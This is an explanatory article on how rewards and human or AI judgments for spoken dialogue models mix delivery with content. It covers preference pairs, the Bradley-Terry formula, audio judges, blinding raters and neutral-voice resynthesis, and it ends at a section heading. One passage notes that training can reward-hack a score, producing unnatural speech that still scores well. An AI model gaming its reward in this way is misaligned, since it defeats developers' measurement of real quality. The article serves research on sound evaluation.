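# Separating delivery from content in rewards for spoken dialogue models

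## How spoken replies are scored and how delivery enters the score

A spoken dialogue model is an AI system that answers speech with speech. Older voice assistants used one program to turn the user's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read it out. Many newer systems use one model for all three steps, so the training that shapes the content of a reply (its words, and whether they are correct, relevant and complete) can also shape its delivery (voice, loudness, pace, pitch movement, emotion and recording quality). Developers steer that training, and rank finished models, using scores from people who listen to the replies or from other AI models that process the audio. The practice is new enough that the survey *WavChat* (2024) described work on fitting spoken dialogue models to human preferences as "virtually absent". Little more than a year later, *Optimizing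 Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) described 165,700 comparisons assembled for this purpose.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. One model answers in a flat, slightly metallic voice that it is not, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and that a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller. A second model answers in a warm, unhurried voice that a normal dose is fine. A listener who does not know the pharmacology is asked which reply is better and picks the warm one. The dataset now contains the prompt, both recordings and her choice, but not her reason. Training on her choice will make everything about the second reply more likely, including the false statement. A listener who knows the drugs and picks the flat reply creates a smaller, opposite problem. Her choice counts against the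 false statement, but it counts equally against the warmth, which was the only good thing about that reply.

### Text tokens and speech tokens

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A spoken dialogue model also has a vocabulary of speech tokens, each representing a short slice of sound, and a speech decoder turns these tokens into a waveform. Step-Audio 2 mini, the open model that *CoSTA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up, uses 25 speech tokens per second of sound. A ten-second answer therefore takes 250 speech tokens, compared with perhaps 30 or 40 text tokens for the same words.

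Models differ in the order in which they produce text and speech. Some write all the text first and then the speech tokens, which *TiCo* (2026) lists as sequential. Others alternate between chunks of text and chunks of speech, or produce both streams at once. In the "Thinker-Talker" design, one part of the model produces the text, and a second part generates speech tokens from that text and the first part's internal representations. According to *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), the text in the alternating and Thinker-Talker designs is in effect a script for the speech.

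A script fixes the words and leaves most of the delivery open. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, write the probability of a whole reply in a form that covers the alternating, parallel and Thinker-Talker designs:

$$\log P(\text{text}, \text{speech} \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(\text{text token}_i \mid c_i) + \sum_j \log P(\text{speech token}_j \mid c_j)$$

Here $x$ is the user's input, and each $c$ is whatever the model conditions on when it emits that token. Most of the content depends on the first sum and most of the delivery on the second, although the speech tokens also carry the pronunciation of the words. A preference for a whole reply does not show which sum is responsible for it, and ordinary preference training changes both.

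### From a choice to a score

A preference pair is two replies to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. A listener can supply the label, but developers often construct pairs so that how a pair is built determines its label. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* starts from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversation. For each turn, the paper's model produced ten candidate texts and ten spoken versions of each text. Spoken versions of the same text have the same words, so a pair of them differs only in delivery.

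Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, built 13,356 pairs of dialogues in two ways. Of these, 10,856 pair a recording of human speakers with a synthetic version of the same words, and the human recording is labeled as better. The other 2,500 pair a stiff, written-style dialogue with a conversational rewrite, both voiced with the same text-to-speech settings. This second set holds delivery only approximately fixed, because changing the wording also changed the sound. Lu and colleagues checked by hand that the fillers and fragments in the rewrites led the speech program to produce more realistic pauses and breaths.

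Pairs are of little use for training until something turns them into numbers for new replies. That is the job of a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give in this form:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

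The left-hand side is the probability that a listener prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$. This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is now the reply that won. Developers take a model that already processes language, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole model. Lu and colleagues did this with a model that accepts audio, so their scores can depend on the sound as well as the words.

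The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding five to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can never fix the absolute level. Speech adds a more troublesome problem, because a reply that leads by one point on content and one point on delivery wins exactly as often as a reply that leads by two points on content. If the better-worded replies in a dataset always came in the more pleasant voice, it would be impossible to separate the effects of content and delivery by collecting more labels of the same kind, and if they usually did, it would take a great many labels.

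A reward model in that position may rely on whichever cause is easier to detect. Lu and colleagues warn, for example, that a model given both noisy YouTube audio and clean studio recordings may score the clean recordings higher even where the dialogue is worse. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern an acoustic shortcut. In an acoustic shortcut, an easily detected cue affects a quality judgment even though it is irrelevant to that quality or gets much more weight than human listeners give it.

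### Audio models in place of listeners

Human listening tests are slow and expensive, so many developers use an audio judge instead, which is an audio-language model instructed to score or compare spoken replies. In *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the user's instruction, two spoken replies and written criteria, and decides whether the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. This is called pairwise judging, whereas in pointwise judging the model scores one clip alone. Manakul and colleagues found pairwise verdicts consistently more reliable, but their judges also showed a bias towards one position in the order of presentation, so a careful tester runs each pair in both orders.

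They compared their judges with 508 human judgments of 13 speech systems, collected on 82 spoken instructions. The best arrangement ranked the systems almost as people did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). That is a good result for a leaderboard but weaker evidence that any single verdict is right, because a ranking averages over many replies. A judge that relied heavily on voice would also rank the systems well if those with better voices tended to give better answers. Chen and colleagues compared model and human judgments of meaning and sound separately, and found closer and steadier agreement on meaning.

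Researchers can use an audio judge's verdict in a ranking, as the label on a preference pair, or as the reward during training. Any bias toward a certain kind of voice carries over into each of these uses. Huo and colleagues found such biases, including a preference for louder copies of the same clip.

### Content, delivery and the fit between them

It helps to write the score of a spoken reply as a sum. Let $w$ be the words of the reply and $a$ its delivery. Then

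$$r(x, w, a) = C(x, w) + D(a) + I(x, w, a)$$

where $C$ is the content part, $D$ the delivery part, and $I$ an interaction, the amount by which this delivery suits or fails to suit these words in this situation. The split needs a convention, since one could otherwise move points from one term to another at will. A convenient one is to choose a neutral voice as the reference. $C$ is then the score that the words would get in the neutral voice. $D$ is the average gain or loss, over many prompts and replies, from switching to delivery $a$. $I$ is what remains.

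In the two-drug example, suppose the correct answer scores 2 points higher on content, the warm voice scores 2.5 points higher on delivery, and the interaction is zero. The warm, wrong reply then scores half a point higher overall than the neutral, correct one, and by the Bradley-Terry formula listeners choose it 62% of the time. If both replies were in the neutral voice, listeners would choose the correct one 88% of the time.

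Delivery affects the score through its interaction with content as well as through its average effect, $D$, so deleting it from the score is not the remedy. Suppose a clinic's voice assistant reads out test results, half of them good and half bad. A cheerful voice adds one point when the result is good and subtracts one when it is bad. The average effect is zero, so $D$ is zero, and a developer who measured only the average would conclude that tone made no difference. Yet the delivery effect, meaning the change in score when only the delivery changes, is a full point up or down in every reply. A developer who removed tone from the score could no longer mark down an assistant that announces a tumour cheerfully. Giving both replies in a pair the same voice cancels $D$, but that voice may still suit one wording better than the other.

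Speech researchers treat fit as a quality in its own right. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, call it emotional appropriateness, the degree to which the emotional tone matches the emotional content of the utterance. They deliberately produced failures, for instance by having a speech program read out the death of a beloved dog in a euphoric voice, and three professional linguists rated the clips. Their agreement on the 46 clips for this quality was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with an uncertainty range from 0.40 to 0.77. Their agreement on whether the stress fell on the right syllable of a word was 0.82. If trained raters agree only moderately about a deliberate mismatch, labels for subtler cases of fit will be noisier still.

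*WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for tone only when the content is reasonable. Unreasonable content gets the lowest score, the right content in the wrong tone gets a middle score, and a reply with both right gets the highest. In one of the paper's examples of a mismatch, a user comes home exhausted and is answered in a cheerful, mocking voice. Scoring replies this way is defensible, and it would give the warm answer about warfarin the lowest score.

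Not every experiment finds an interaction between delivery and content. In *Developing Voices for Smart Homes* (Boye, 2007), 40 people aged 27 to 76 rated how suitable messages were, with two levels of voice emotion crossed with two levels of message content, and the two factors did not interact. One small experiment with the synthetic voices of 2007 is weak evidence against the idea, but it is a reason to measure fit for the voices and listeners at hand rather than assume it.

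The starkest evidence that delivery can affect a listener's judgment of facts comes from an experiment on Mandarin speech, *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It had 36 Chinese participants (mean age 22.6) do simulated shopping and question-answering tasks. All the voices were synthetic and female, and a separate group of 24 people had checked beforehand that they came across as intended. Each participant heard neutral speech and also authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain speech, at a normal and an exaggerated strength. In one question-answering task, participants chose among several pieces of information, including a false one that the experimenters had singled out. They chose the false item 22.7% of the time with a neutral voice and 77.3% of the time with an authoritative one. An emotional voice raised the figure from 27.2%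 to 81.8%, and a friendly one from 34.8% to 55.9%.

The percentages just given support the claim that, among these young listeners, a change of voice went with a very large shift towards a false answer. They do not establish Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that voice influenced people more than the text did. The experiment did not vary the quality of the text and the voice independently, so it did not measure a content effect to compare with the delivery effect. The researchers also made small adjustments to the texts to suit the voices. The comparison with text rests on interviews afterwards, in which six participants said that voice often outweighed content.

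In the same experiment, participants rated their trust in an answer on a seven-point scale. A friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42 and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85, while an emotional voice raised it slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject. For question answering, 21 of the 36 participants favoured plainer, more authoritative voices, but that kind of voice also drew participants to the false answer. A score that rewards a voice for suiting the subject therefore also needs some safeguard for content, or it will reward a model for sounding like an expert while being wrong.

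### Four questions for any remedy

Some proposed remedies change the question listeners answer or the audio they hear. Others change the statistical analysis, the reward model, or the training rule. They can be compared using four questions.

1. Does the content score stay the same when only the delivery changes? In the notation above, $C$ depends on the prompt and the words and on nothing else. The test is to voice one text in several ways and see whether its content score moves.

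2. Does a correct flat reply beat a wrong warm one? A method can measure content perfectly and still fail here, if it then adds a delivery score with so much weight that the warm reply wins anyway.

3. Does a fitting tone still earn credit? A score computed from the transcript alone passes the first test by construction and, as long as it can tell right answers from wrong ones, the second as well. It fails this one, because it gives the bright and the sober announcement of a tumour the same mark.

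4. Does the separation survive when developers train a model against the score? A score may behave well on the replies that today's models happen to produce. Training is a search for replies that score higher, and it can find ones that nobody tested; Chen and colleagues warn that such reward hacking can produce speech that scores well while sounding unnatural.

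## Rating the transcript and the audio separately

The simplest remedy is to collect two scores for each reply. Raters score the content from the transcript and the delivery from the audio, and the developer keeps the two scores separate until there is a reason to combine them.

### What readers and listeners score

Chen and colleagues printed both rubrics in an appendix to *WavAlign*. Raters score content from 1 to 5 using the transcript, judging accuracy, relevance, completeness and coherence. A 5 is a fully correct, well-organised answer with the important details, a 3 is partly right and usable with caveats, and a 1 is wrong or off topic. Raters score delivery from 1 to 5 using the audio, judging clarity, fluency, pronunciation, pacing, intonation and whether the emotion suits the context. They do not lower the score merely because a voice sounds synthetic. Raters who are unsure between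 two adjacent scores normally give the lower one. When several people score the same reply, the researchers average their scores separately for each scale.

Averaging matters because single raters are unreliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated chatbot answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, with some reading the answers and others hearing them in a synthetic voice. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences between ratings come from the answers and near 0 when they come from the raters and from noise. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio with a single rater, and 0.74 and 0.81 for the average of about nine raters. These people rated overall quality. Ratings based on a rubric about factual accuracy should depend less on taste, but one reader's score is still a weak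 basis for a training label.

In the example of the two drugs, a reader who knows pharmacology might give the correct answer a 5 and the false one a 1, while a listener gives their voices a 3 and a 5 respectively. The developer can then see that the false but warm reply scored higher only on voice. Even without the distraction of the voice, a reader who does not know the drugs may still score the false answer as highly as the correct one, so content raters also need expertise, a reference answer or time to check.

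### Telling raters to ignore the voice, or not letting them hear it

Separate rating can mean two designs. In separation by instruction, one rater hears the whole reply and follows a rubric instruction to ignore the voice when scoring the content. In separation by blinding, the rater scores the content from the transcript without having heard the reply. The same person can then rate the audio, as long as she commits to a content score before listening.

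The choice matters because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgments of particular traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a filmed interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him answer questions warmly, and half saw him answer coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent was also much less popular with those who saw the cold version. When the researchers asked 34 of the students whether their liking for him had affected these ratings, most said it had not, and students generally still denied it when pressed afterwards. Another 34 students watched the interviews with the sound off, and their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions.

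An instruction to ignore the voice can work only if raters notice when the voice is influencing them, and these students did not notice the influence on their own ratings. Cutting the sound removed the influence without any effort from them. The experiment is a good reason to prefer blinding, but it doesn't show how much a well-written instruction would achieve, because nobody told the students to set their liking aside. It also concerned looks and accents, not the truth of statements.

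A correlation between content and delivery scores does not by itself establish a halo. *Nature and consequences of halo error* explains that some traits really do go together, while others only seem to because of the way people rate them. Better spoken dialogue models may well have both better answers and better voices. Broukhim and colleagues got round part of the problem by collecting many ratings of each clip. Among people who heard the same clip, those who rated its audio quality higher also rated the response higher, by about 7.8 points for each standard deviation of the audio rating. Real differences between clips cannot explain this pattern. It might arise because some raters score everything highly, or because liking the answer makes people rate the sound higher, rather than the reverse.

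Prompts that tell a judge to separate content from delivery are nevertheless easy to find in current work. The scoring prompt in *EchoChat* (2026) contains the line "do NOT lower content because audio is bad", along with its converse. Chen and colleagues give an AI judge a spoken answer and tell it to "COMPLETELY IGNORE the acoustic quality". Blinding an AI judge to the audio takes almost no effort, since a developer can send only the transcript to a text model.

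Their protocol for human raters is harder to classify. Raters use a transcript to score content and audio to score delivery, but they score each reply on both scales, which suggests that the same people did both. The paper doesn't give the number of raters or the order in which they read and listened. If any raters heard a reply before scoring its content, they had only the instructions to keep its delivery from influencing that score.

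The same is true of a listening test that Chen and colleagues ran on their finished model. For each item, three annotators heard one reply from this model and one from the original, without knowing which was which, and chose the more helpful and the more natural. They heard both voices while judging helpfulness. The finished model won 63.8% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 66.2% on naturalness. It may have improved in both respects, or an improvement in one may have raised its score on the other.

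Only the content rating can be fully blinded, because a delivery rater needs to hear the words to judge whether the tone fits them. In the notation introduced earlier, the reader's score measures $C$, while the listener's score measures a mixture of $D$ and $I$ that may include some of $C$. For example, a listener who recognises that the warfarin advice is dangerous may well give the warm voice a lower mark. This is less harmful than the voice influencing the content rating, since the content score is unaffected.

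### How far AI judges agree with people on each scale

Chen and colleagues used their two scales to test whether AI judges score replies as people do. They gave 40 prompts to each of two open spoken dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and sampled eight replies per prompt. A few samples failed, leaving 318 and 319 replies, which people and five AI judges scored for content and delivery. Developers often build preference pairs from several replies to one prompt, so agreement within a prompt is the most relevant measure. The researchers calculated it by computing the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores for each prompt, then averaging over prompts.

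| Judge | VITA-Audio, content | VITA-Audio, delivery | Kimi-Audio, content | Kimi-Audio, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Every judge agreed with people more on content than on delivery. Part of that gap would appear even for a judge equally good at both, because the human delivery scores varied less within a prompt. When eight replies sound much alike, small errors are enough to change their order. On VITA-Audio, the within-prompt variance of the human scores was 0.39 for delivery and 1.07 for content. On Kimi-Audio, it was 0.51 for delivery and 0.91 for content.

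A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a judge's score is the human score plus an independent error with variance $e$. If the human scores have variance $v$, the correlation between the two is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v + e}}$$

For Gemini-3-Flash on VITA-Audio, a content correlation of 0.70 with $v = 1.07$ implies an error variance of about 1.12. The same error variance with $v = 0.39$ would give a delivery correlation of 0.51, but the actual figure was 0.29. The narrower spread accounts for about half of the gap between the content and delivery correlations. It also accounts for about half of the gap for Kimi-Audio, where the calculation predicts a delivery correlation of 0.59 and the actual figure was 0.51. These shares are approximate because the formula applies to ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations.

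The judge's average errors also suggest that it was worse at scoring delivery, at least on one model. On VITA-Audio, Gemini-3-Flash's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.55 points on content and 0.89 on delivery, even though the delivery scores varied less. On Kimi-Audio, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.67. When the researchers pooled all the Kimi-Audio replies instead of ranking them prompt by prompt, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human scores on both scales. A judge can thus do equally well on content and delivery in a pooled test and still be much worse at ranking replies to the same prompt by delivery than by content.

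The study doesn't measure how well people agree with each other, so human disagreement about voices may explain some of the remaining gap between judges and people. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for real-world usability and 0.76 for prosody in one set of human ratings. Those ratings are of translation rather than dialogue, but they suggest that people may find it harder to agree on delivery.

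### One vote, several verdicts, or separate tests

The main alternative to separate scores is one vote on the whole reply. In *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), listeners hear a spoken request and two anonymous replies and must choose a winner, with no ties. Nineteen annotators made 432 such choices, and when two people labelled the same comparison, they agreed 83.7% of the time. For a larger set of 1,001 comparisons, the researchers used Gemini 2.5-Pro as the judge. They gave it three criteria (following the instruction, expressiveness and sound quality) but requested one verdict.

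In that larger set, the voice model Doubao beat GPT-4o-realtime in 71% of their head-to-head comparisons. Jiang and colleagues consider Doubao weaker in knowledge and name its colloquial, expressive delivery as a likely reason for its wins. The votes alone cannot confirm this, but the ratings by subject hint at it. GPT-4o-realtime had the higher rating in medical consultation (1124 against 1056) and Doubao in social interaction (1133 against 1057).

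*Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single vote with Human Chain-of-Thought annotation. A listener judges two replies on content, voice quality (naturalness, mispronunciations, pops and echoes) and paralinguistics (whether the reply picks up the user's tone and uses a suitable or requested one) before giving an overall verdict. For each judgment, she decides whether each reply is acceptable and compares them only if both are. The labels are a win for either reply, "both good" and "both bad".

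The researchers relabelled 314 English pairs from S2S-Arena and 497 pairs from SpeakBench, the collection of human judgments behind *AudioJudge*. One student annotated each dataset, and a second, independent rating of a random subset measured human agreement. The table shows the published percentages beside a rough correction for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction uses the published label counts and assumes that the second rating had the same proportion of each label and that wins were split evenly between the two replies.

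| Quality | SpeakBench, agreement | SpeakBench, corrected | S2S-Arena, agreement | S2S-Arena, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76% | 0.68 | 73% | 0.64 |
| Voice quality | 60% | 0.46 | 48% | 0.19 |
| Paralinguistics | 82% | 0.53 | 75% | 0.60 |

Correcting for chance agreement changes the order of the three labels. Paralinguistics has the highest raw agreement, but the SpeakBench annotator labelled 383 of the 497 pairs "both bad" on that quality, and two people who used the label that often at random would agree 61% of the time. After correction, content is the most reliable label on both datasets, and agreement on voice quality in S2S-Arena is only a little better than chance.

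The same person heard the audio for every verdict, so the separation relied on instructions alone. It also rarely changed which reply won. Chandra and colleagues collected overall verdicts without the three preliminary questions as well, and where both methods produced a winner, it was the same reply in 97.5% of SpeakBench pairs and 99% of S2S-Arena pairs. Most of the changes were between a win and a tie. Either the voice had seldom misled these annotators, or answering three questions after hearing everything did not undo its influence.

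The "both bad" label exposed a fault in forced votes. The annotator found both replies unacceptable overall in 181 of the 314 S2S-Arena pairs, but the original data recorded a winner for all 181.

Another result from Chandra and colleagues counts against the assumption that a pleasant voice dominates single votes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the original labels from the transcripts alone. It was right on 78.8% of S2S-Arena pairs, against 78.6% with the audio, and on 59.8% of SpeakBench pairs, against 51.4%. They conclude that the original labels give too much weight to text. The model may also have made poor use of the audio, or the systems with better words may have had better voices. Even so, the transcripts alone were enough to predict most of the listeners' choices in a benchmark built around tone.

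*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the test prompts instead of the ratings. Each dialogue tests meaning, tone or awareness of background sound. Raters either choose between two replies with the tested ability in mind or check one reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and the reply's score is the share it meets. With human raters, GPT-4o Realtime led Qwen-Omni-Turbo by 88.6 to 76.1 on meaning but trailed it by 73.8 to 78.8 on tone. A single overall score would not show this reversal. But the raters heard the audio throughout, so a voice could still affect the scores for meaning. They also did not score each reply on both meaning and tone, so a developer could not tell from the scores whether a particular wrong answer had won because of its voice.

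### What a transcript leaves out

Rating content from the transcript alone keeps the voice from influencing the content score, but it also hides meaning that only the voice conveys. "That went well" can be praise or a complaint, depending on the tone. "Take the *white* tablet tonight" corrects a listener who has picked up the wrong tablet, while stressing "tonight" instead corrects one who meant to wait until morning. If a language learner asks how to pronounce a word, good and bad demonstrations can have identical transcripts. S2S-Arena includes tasks on sarcasm, emphasis and pronunciation for this reason.

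Judging by the transcript alone can even lead to choosing the wrong reply. In one SpeakBench example from Chandra and colleagues, a user asks for the alphabet in the deep, authoritative voice of a film-trailer narrator. One system does this. The other speaks a stage direction about a deep, dramatic voice aloud, then reads the letters in a robotic voice and adds a joke about letters never being the same. The human annotator preferred the first system, but an AI judge given only the transcripts preferred the second.

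Errors in names and numbers are more serious, and the risk depends on where the transcript comes from. The spoken dialogue model's own text output contains the intended words, but the audio may differ. A transcript produced from the audio by a speech recogniser, as in the work of Chandra and colleagues, can make the rating too low or too high. If the recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" for a correctly spoken "fifteen", the reader will mark down a good answer. If it correctly spells a drug name that the voice garbled, the reader will pass a bad one. Comparing the model's text output with the recogniser's transcript and sending any disagreement to a listener would catch many of these cases.

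Listening alone can miss word-level faults too. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked four audio judges to rate general naturalness, only two Gemini models responded to these faults, and only when they also had the transcript. A separate check by someone with both the transcript and the audio is better. The rubric in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) includes a 1–5 score for the pronunciation of named entities, with a list of each entity, its type and whether the agent said it correctly. The rubric groups this score with clarity and prosody, but it belongs with content when the entity is a drug or a dose.

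Another fix is to write the missing cues into the transcript. Du and colleagues found that when AI judges heard the raw audio, their scores for non-verbal qualities had almost no rank correlation with human scores. With transcripts that included tags for events such as laughter, the correlation was often above 0.85. But tags make content ratings less blind, since a rater who sees a reply tagged "warm" learns something about its delivery. A developer could use the tags only for prompts where the meaning depends on tone.

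### Length on the page and in the ear

Readers can skim and go back, while listeners have to take in an answer at the speed of the voice. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, text trials took 79 seconds on average and audio trials took 136. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the estimated effect was larger for readers (4.9 points) than for listeners (3.5 points), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In MTalk-Bench, human raters who heard the replies also tended to prefer the longer one, choosing it 56.5% of the time.

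A content score from readers can therefore push a model towards answers that are too long to follow by ear. The rubric in *WavAlign* gives credit for completeness and key details but has no item on whether a person could take in the answer at one hearing. Listeners may also want different content from readers. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. A content rubric for speech could state that the user will hear the answer once, and the playing time could appear beside the transcript so that readers can take length into account without hearing the voice.

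## Replaying both replies in one neutral voice

In neutral-voice resynthesis, a developer turns the words of both replies back into speech with one text-to-speech voice, then asks a new group of people which reply they prefer. Like a transcript, this removes the original delivery, but it better shows how an answer works on someone who hears it once. If the warm reply about warfarin loses its lead when both replies use the same voice, the lead came from its delivery. As with a transcript, judging the facts still requires someone who knows the drugs.

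### The procedure

The words can come from the text the model produced alongside its speech, or from a speech recogniser run on the audio. Either source works if the developer uses the same one for both replies. A recogniser may drop an "um" or a comma that the model's text includes, and a speech synthesiser will pause at the comma, so mixing sources could give the replies different rhythms.

The developer then synthesises both replies with the same voice and speed setting, and no instructions about emotion. Broukhim and colleagues used Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model, at its default settings, with a female voice they considered neutral and clear. They checked all the clips by hand and replaced those with poor audio. When they later tried other voices, they transcribed every new clip and checked that the words matched the transcript of the first version.

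One voice can still produce louder and softer clips, so the next step is to match loudness. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, set every clip to the same speech level. They also passed the clips through a simulated telephone line, which reduced differences in audio quality. They presented each comparison in both orders, to different listeners. Order matters because people tend to favour what they heard last. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants rated the second reply about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

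Different people should judge the original and neutral versions, since anyone who has heard the warm voice may remember it. Both groups should answer the same question and hear the same context. Girard and colleagues played the customer's preceding turn before each pair. A developer can likewise play the user's own recording, so that judges hear the mood the reply has to respond to.

### Four versions of the same reply

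Comparing the original audio with the neutral voice shows how much delivery matters but not which part of it. A developer can add an intermediate version by converting both replies to one target speaker's voice. Voice conversion changes the timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people who say the same words at the same pitch and speed, but keeps most or all of the prosody. The developer can then compare four versions of each reply: the original audio, the converted audio, the neutral voice and the written text.

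| Version | What people can still judge | What has gone since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | Words, prosody, timbre, faults in the audio | |
| Converted voice | Words and prosody | The original timbre |
| Neutral voice | Words, spoken in one style | The original prosody and emotion |
| Text | Words on a page | The experience of hearing them |

In an invented example, separate groups of listeners compare replies A and B, and A wins 64% of the votes in the original audio, 59% in the converted voice and 51% in the neutral voice. Among readers, A wins 47%. The delivery effect is 64 − 51 = 13 percentage points, of which 5 disappear when the timbre is replaced and 8 when the prosody is replaced too. The further 4-point difference between neutral-voice listeners and readers is not due to either model's voice.

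A figure like 13 points needs a margin of error. With 100 independent votes in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 27 points, so the delivery effect might be zero. With 400 votes in each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 20 points.

Percentage points are also awkward to average over many pairs, because a pair that is already lopsided has less room to move. The Bradley-Terry model suggests using log-odds instead:

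$$\ln\frac{0.64}{0.36} - \ln\frac{0.51}{0.49} = 0.58 - 0.04 = 0.54$$

This 0.54 is A's advantage over B in $D + I$, the delivery and interaction parts of the score, because the neutral-voice comparison contains only $C$ under the earlier convention. The same advantage would move a pair from 90% to only 94%.

An effect of this size would not be unusual. Girard and colleagues had six commercial text-to-speech systems speak the same 120 customer-service turns and asked listeners which agent they would rather talk to. Listeners chose ElevenLabs over an average system 61% of the time and Deepgram 40% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose ElevenLabs over Deepgram about 70% of the time. However, listeners in that experiment could choose only on delivery, because both agents said the same words.

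Voice conversion is the least tidy of the four versions because programs differ in what they change. In *MSR-Codec* (2025), the researchers swapped only the part of a recording's code that represents the speaker, and the average pitch stayed close to the original speaker's. A high voice and a low voice will therefore still differ in pitch after this kind of conversion. *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025) compares Vevo-Timbre, which preserves the speaking style of the source, with Vevo-Voice, which also imitates the style of the target. A developer who wants to isolate timbre needs a program like Vevo-Timbre.

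Conversion can also preserve traces of the original voice or make the speech less clear. According to *SemAlignVC* (2025), common speech encodings retain much information about the speaker, which can leak into the converted speech. Suda, Takamichi and Fukayama (2025), in *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora*, found that a speech recogniser made more errors on converted speech than on natural speech, especially for the female speakers. If reply A loses votes after conversion, the cause may be slurred consonants rather than the loss of the original timbre.

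The system that Suda and colleagues built makes a voice sound more or less likable while preserving the speaker's identity and the words. In a test with 100 listeners, it worked for three of four speakers. A developer could also use it to make a likable and an unlikable copy of one reply and check whether raters give both the same content score. The system can change the speed of speech too, so the two copies might differ in more than likability.

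### Hearing and reading the same answers

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim and colleagues) covers the last step in the series, from neutral voice to text. It shows what changes when people hear an answer in a plain voice instead of reading it. It cannot show how much a model's own delivery affects listeners, because it contains no original model speech.

The researchers drew 100 exchanges from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and 21 language models, including 25 from the tenth of conversations in which the two answers differed most in length. After exclusions, 46 people heard the answers and 48 read them. Each participant was due to rate 20 pairs, which gave about nine ratings per answer in each group. Listeners had to play every clip to the end once and could then replay it. Both groups read the earlier part of the conversation.

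The two panels' average ratings were about equally reliable, but the panels preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts.

When listeners preferred one answer, their ratings of the two also differed by less than readers' ratings did, with an average gap of 27.9 points (median 20) for listeners and 41.7 (median 34) for readers. A developer who turned ratings into labels by treating any gap under 30 points as a tie would keep most of the readers' preferences but discard more than half of the listeners'.

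The pair on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggests why listeners gave less credit for length than readers did. Asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three elaborate facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the single fact, 91 to 58, and one listener complained that the longer answer "went off course". In another pair, one answer ended with invented dialogue. Readers could skip it and hardly minded, but listeners rated that answer 41 points below the other.

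Listening made some faults harder to notice. One prompt asked for a six-month story arc for professional wrestling, and the livelier answer crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. Listeners preferred it, although readers marked it down. Broukhim and colleagues point out that a structure is harder to check in 72 seconds of narration than on a page. These pairs are the most extreme of the 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the gaps, but they suggest using a neutral-voice panel to judge whether an answer is easy to follow and readers to check whether it is complete and correct.

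The link between ratings of sound and substance, described in the previous section, arose even though every clip used the same voice. Allowing for perceived sound quality barely changed the effect of length (3.3 points instead of 3.5) or of hearing an answer second (2.3 instead of 2.6), so neither effect seems to be a by-product of sound quality.

### What agreement on 53 prompts can show

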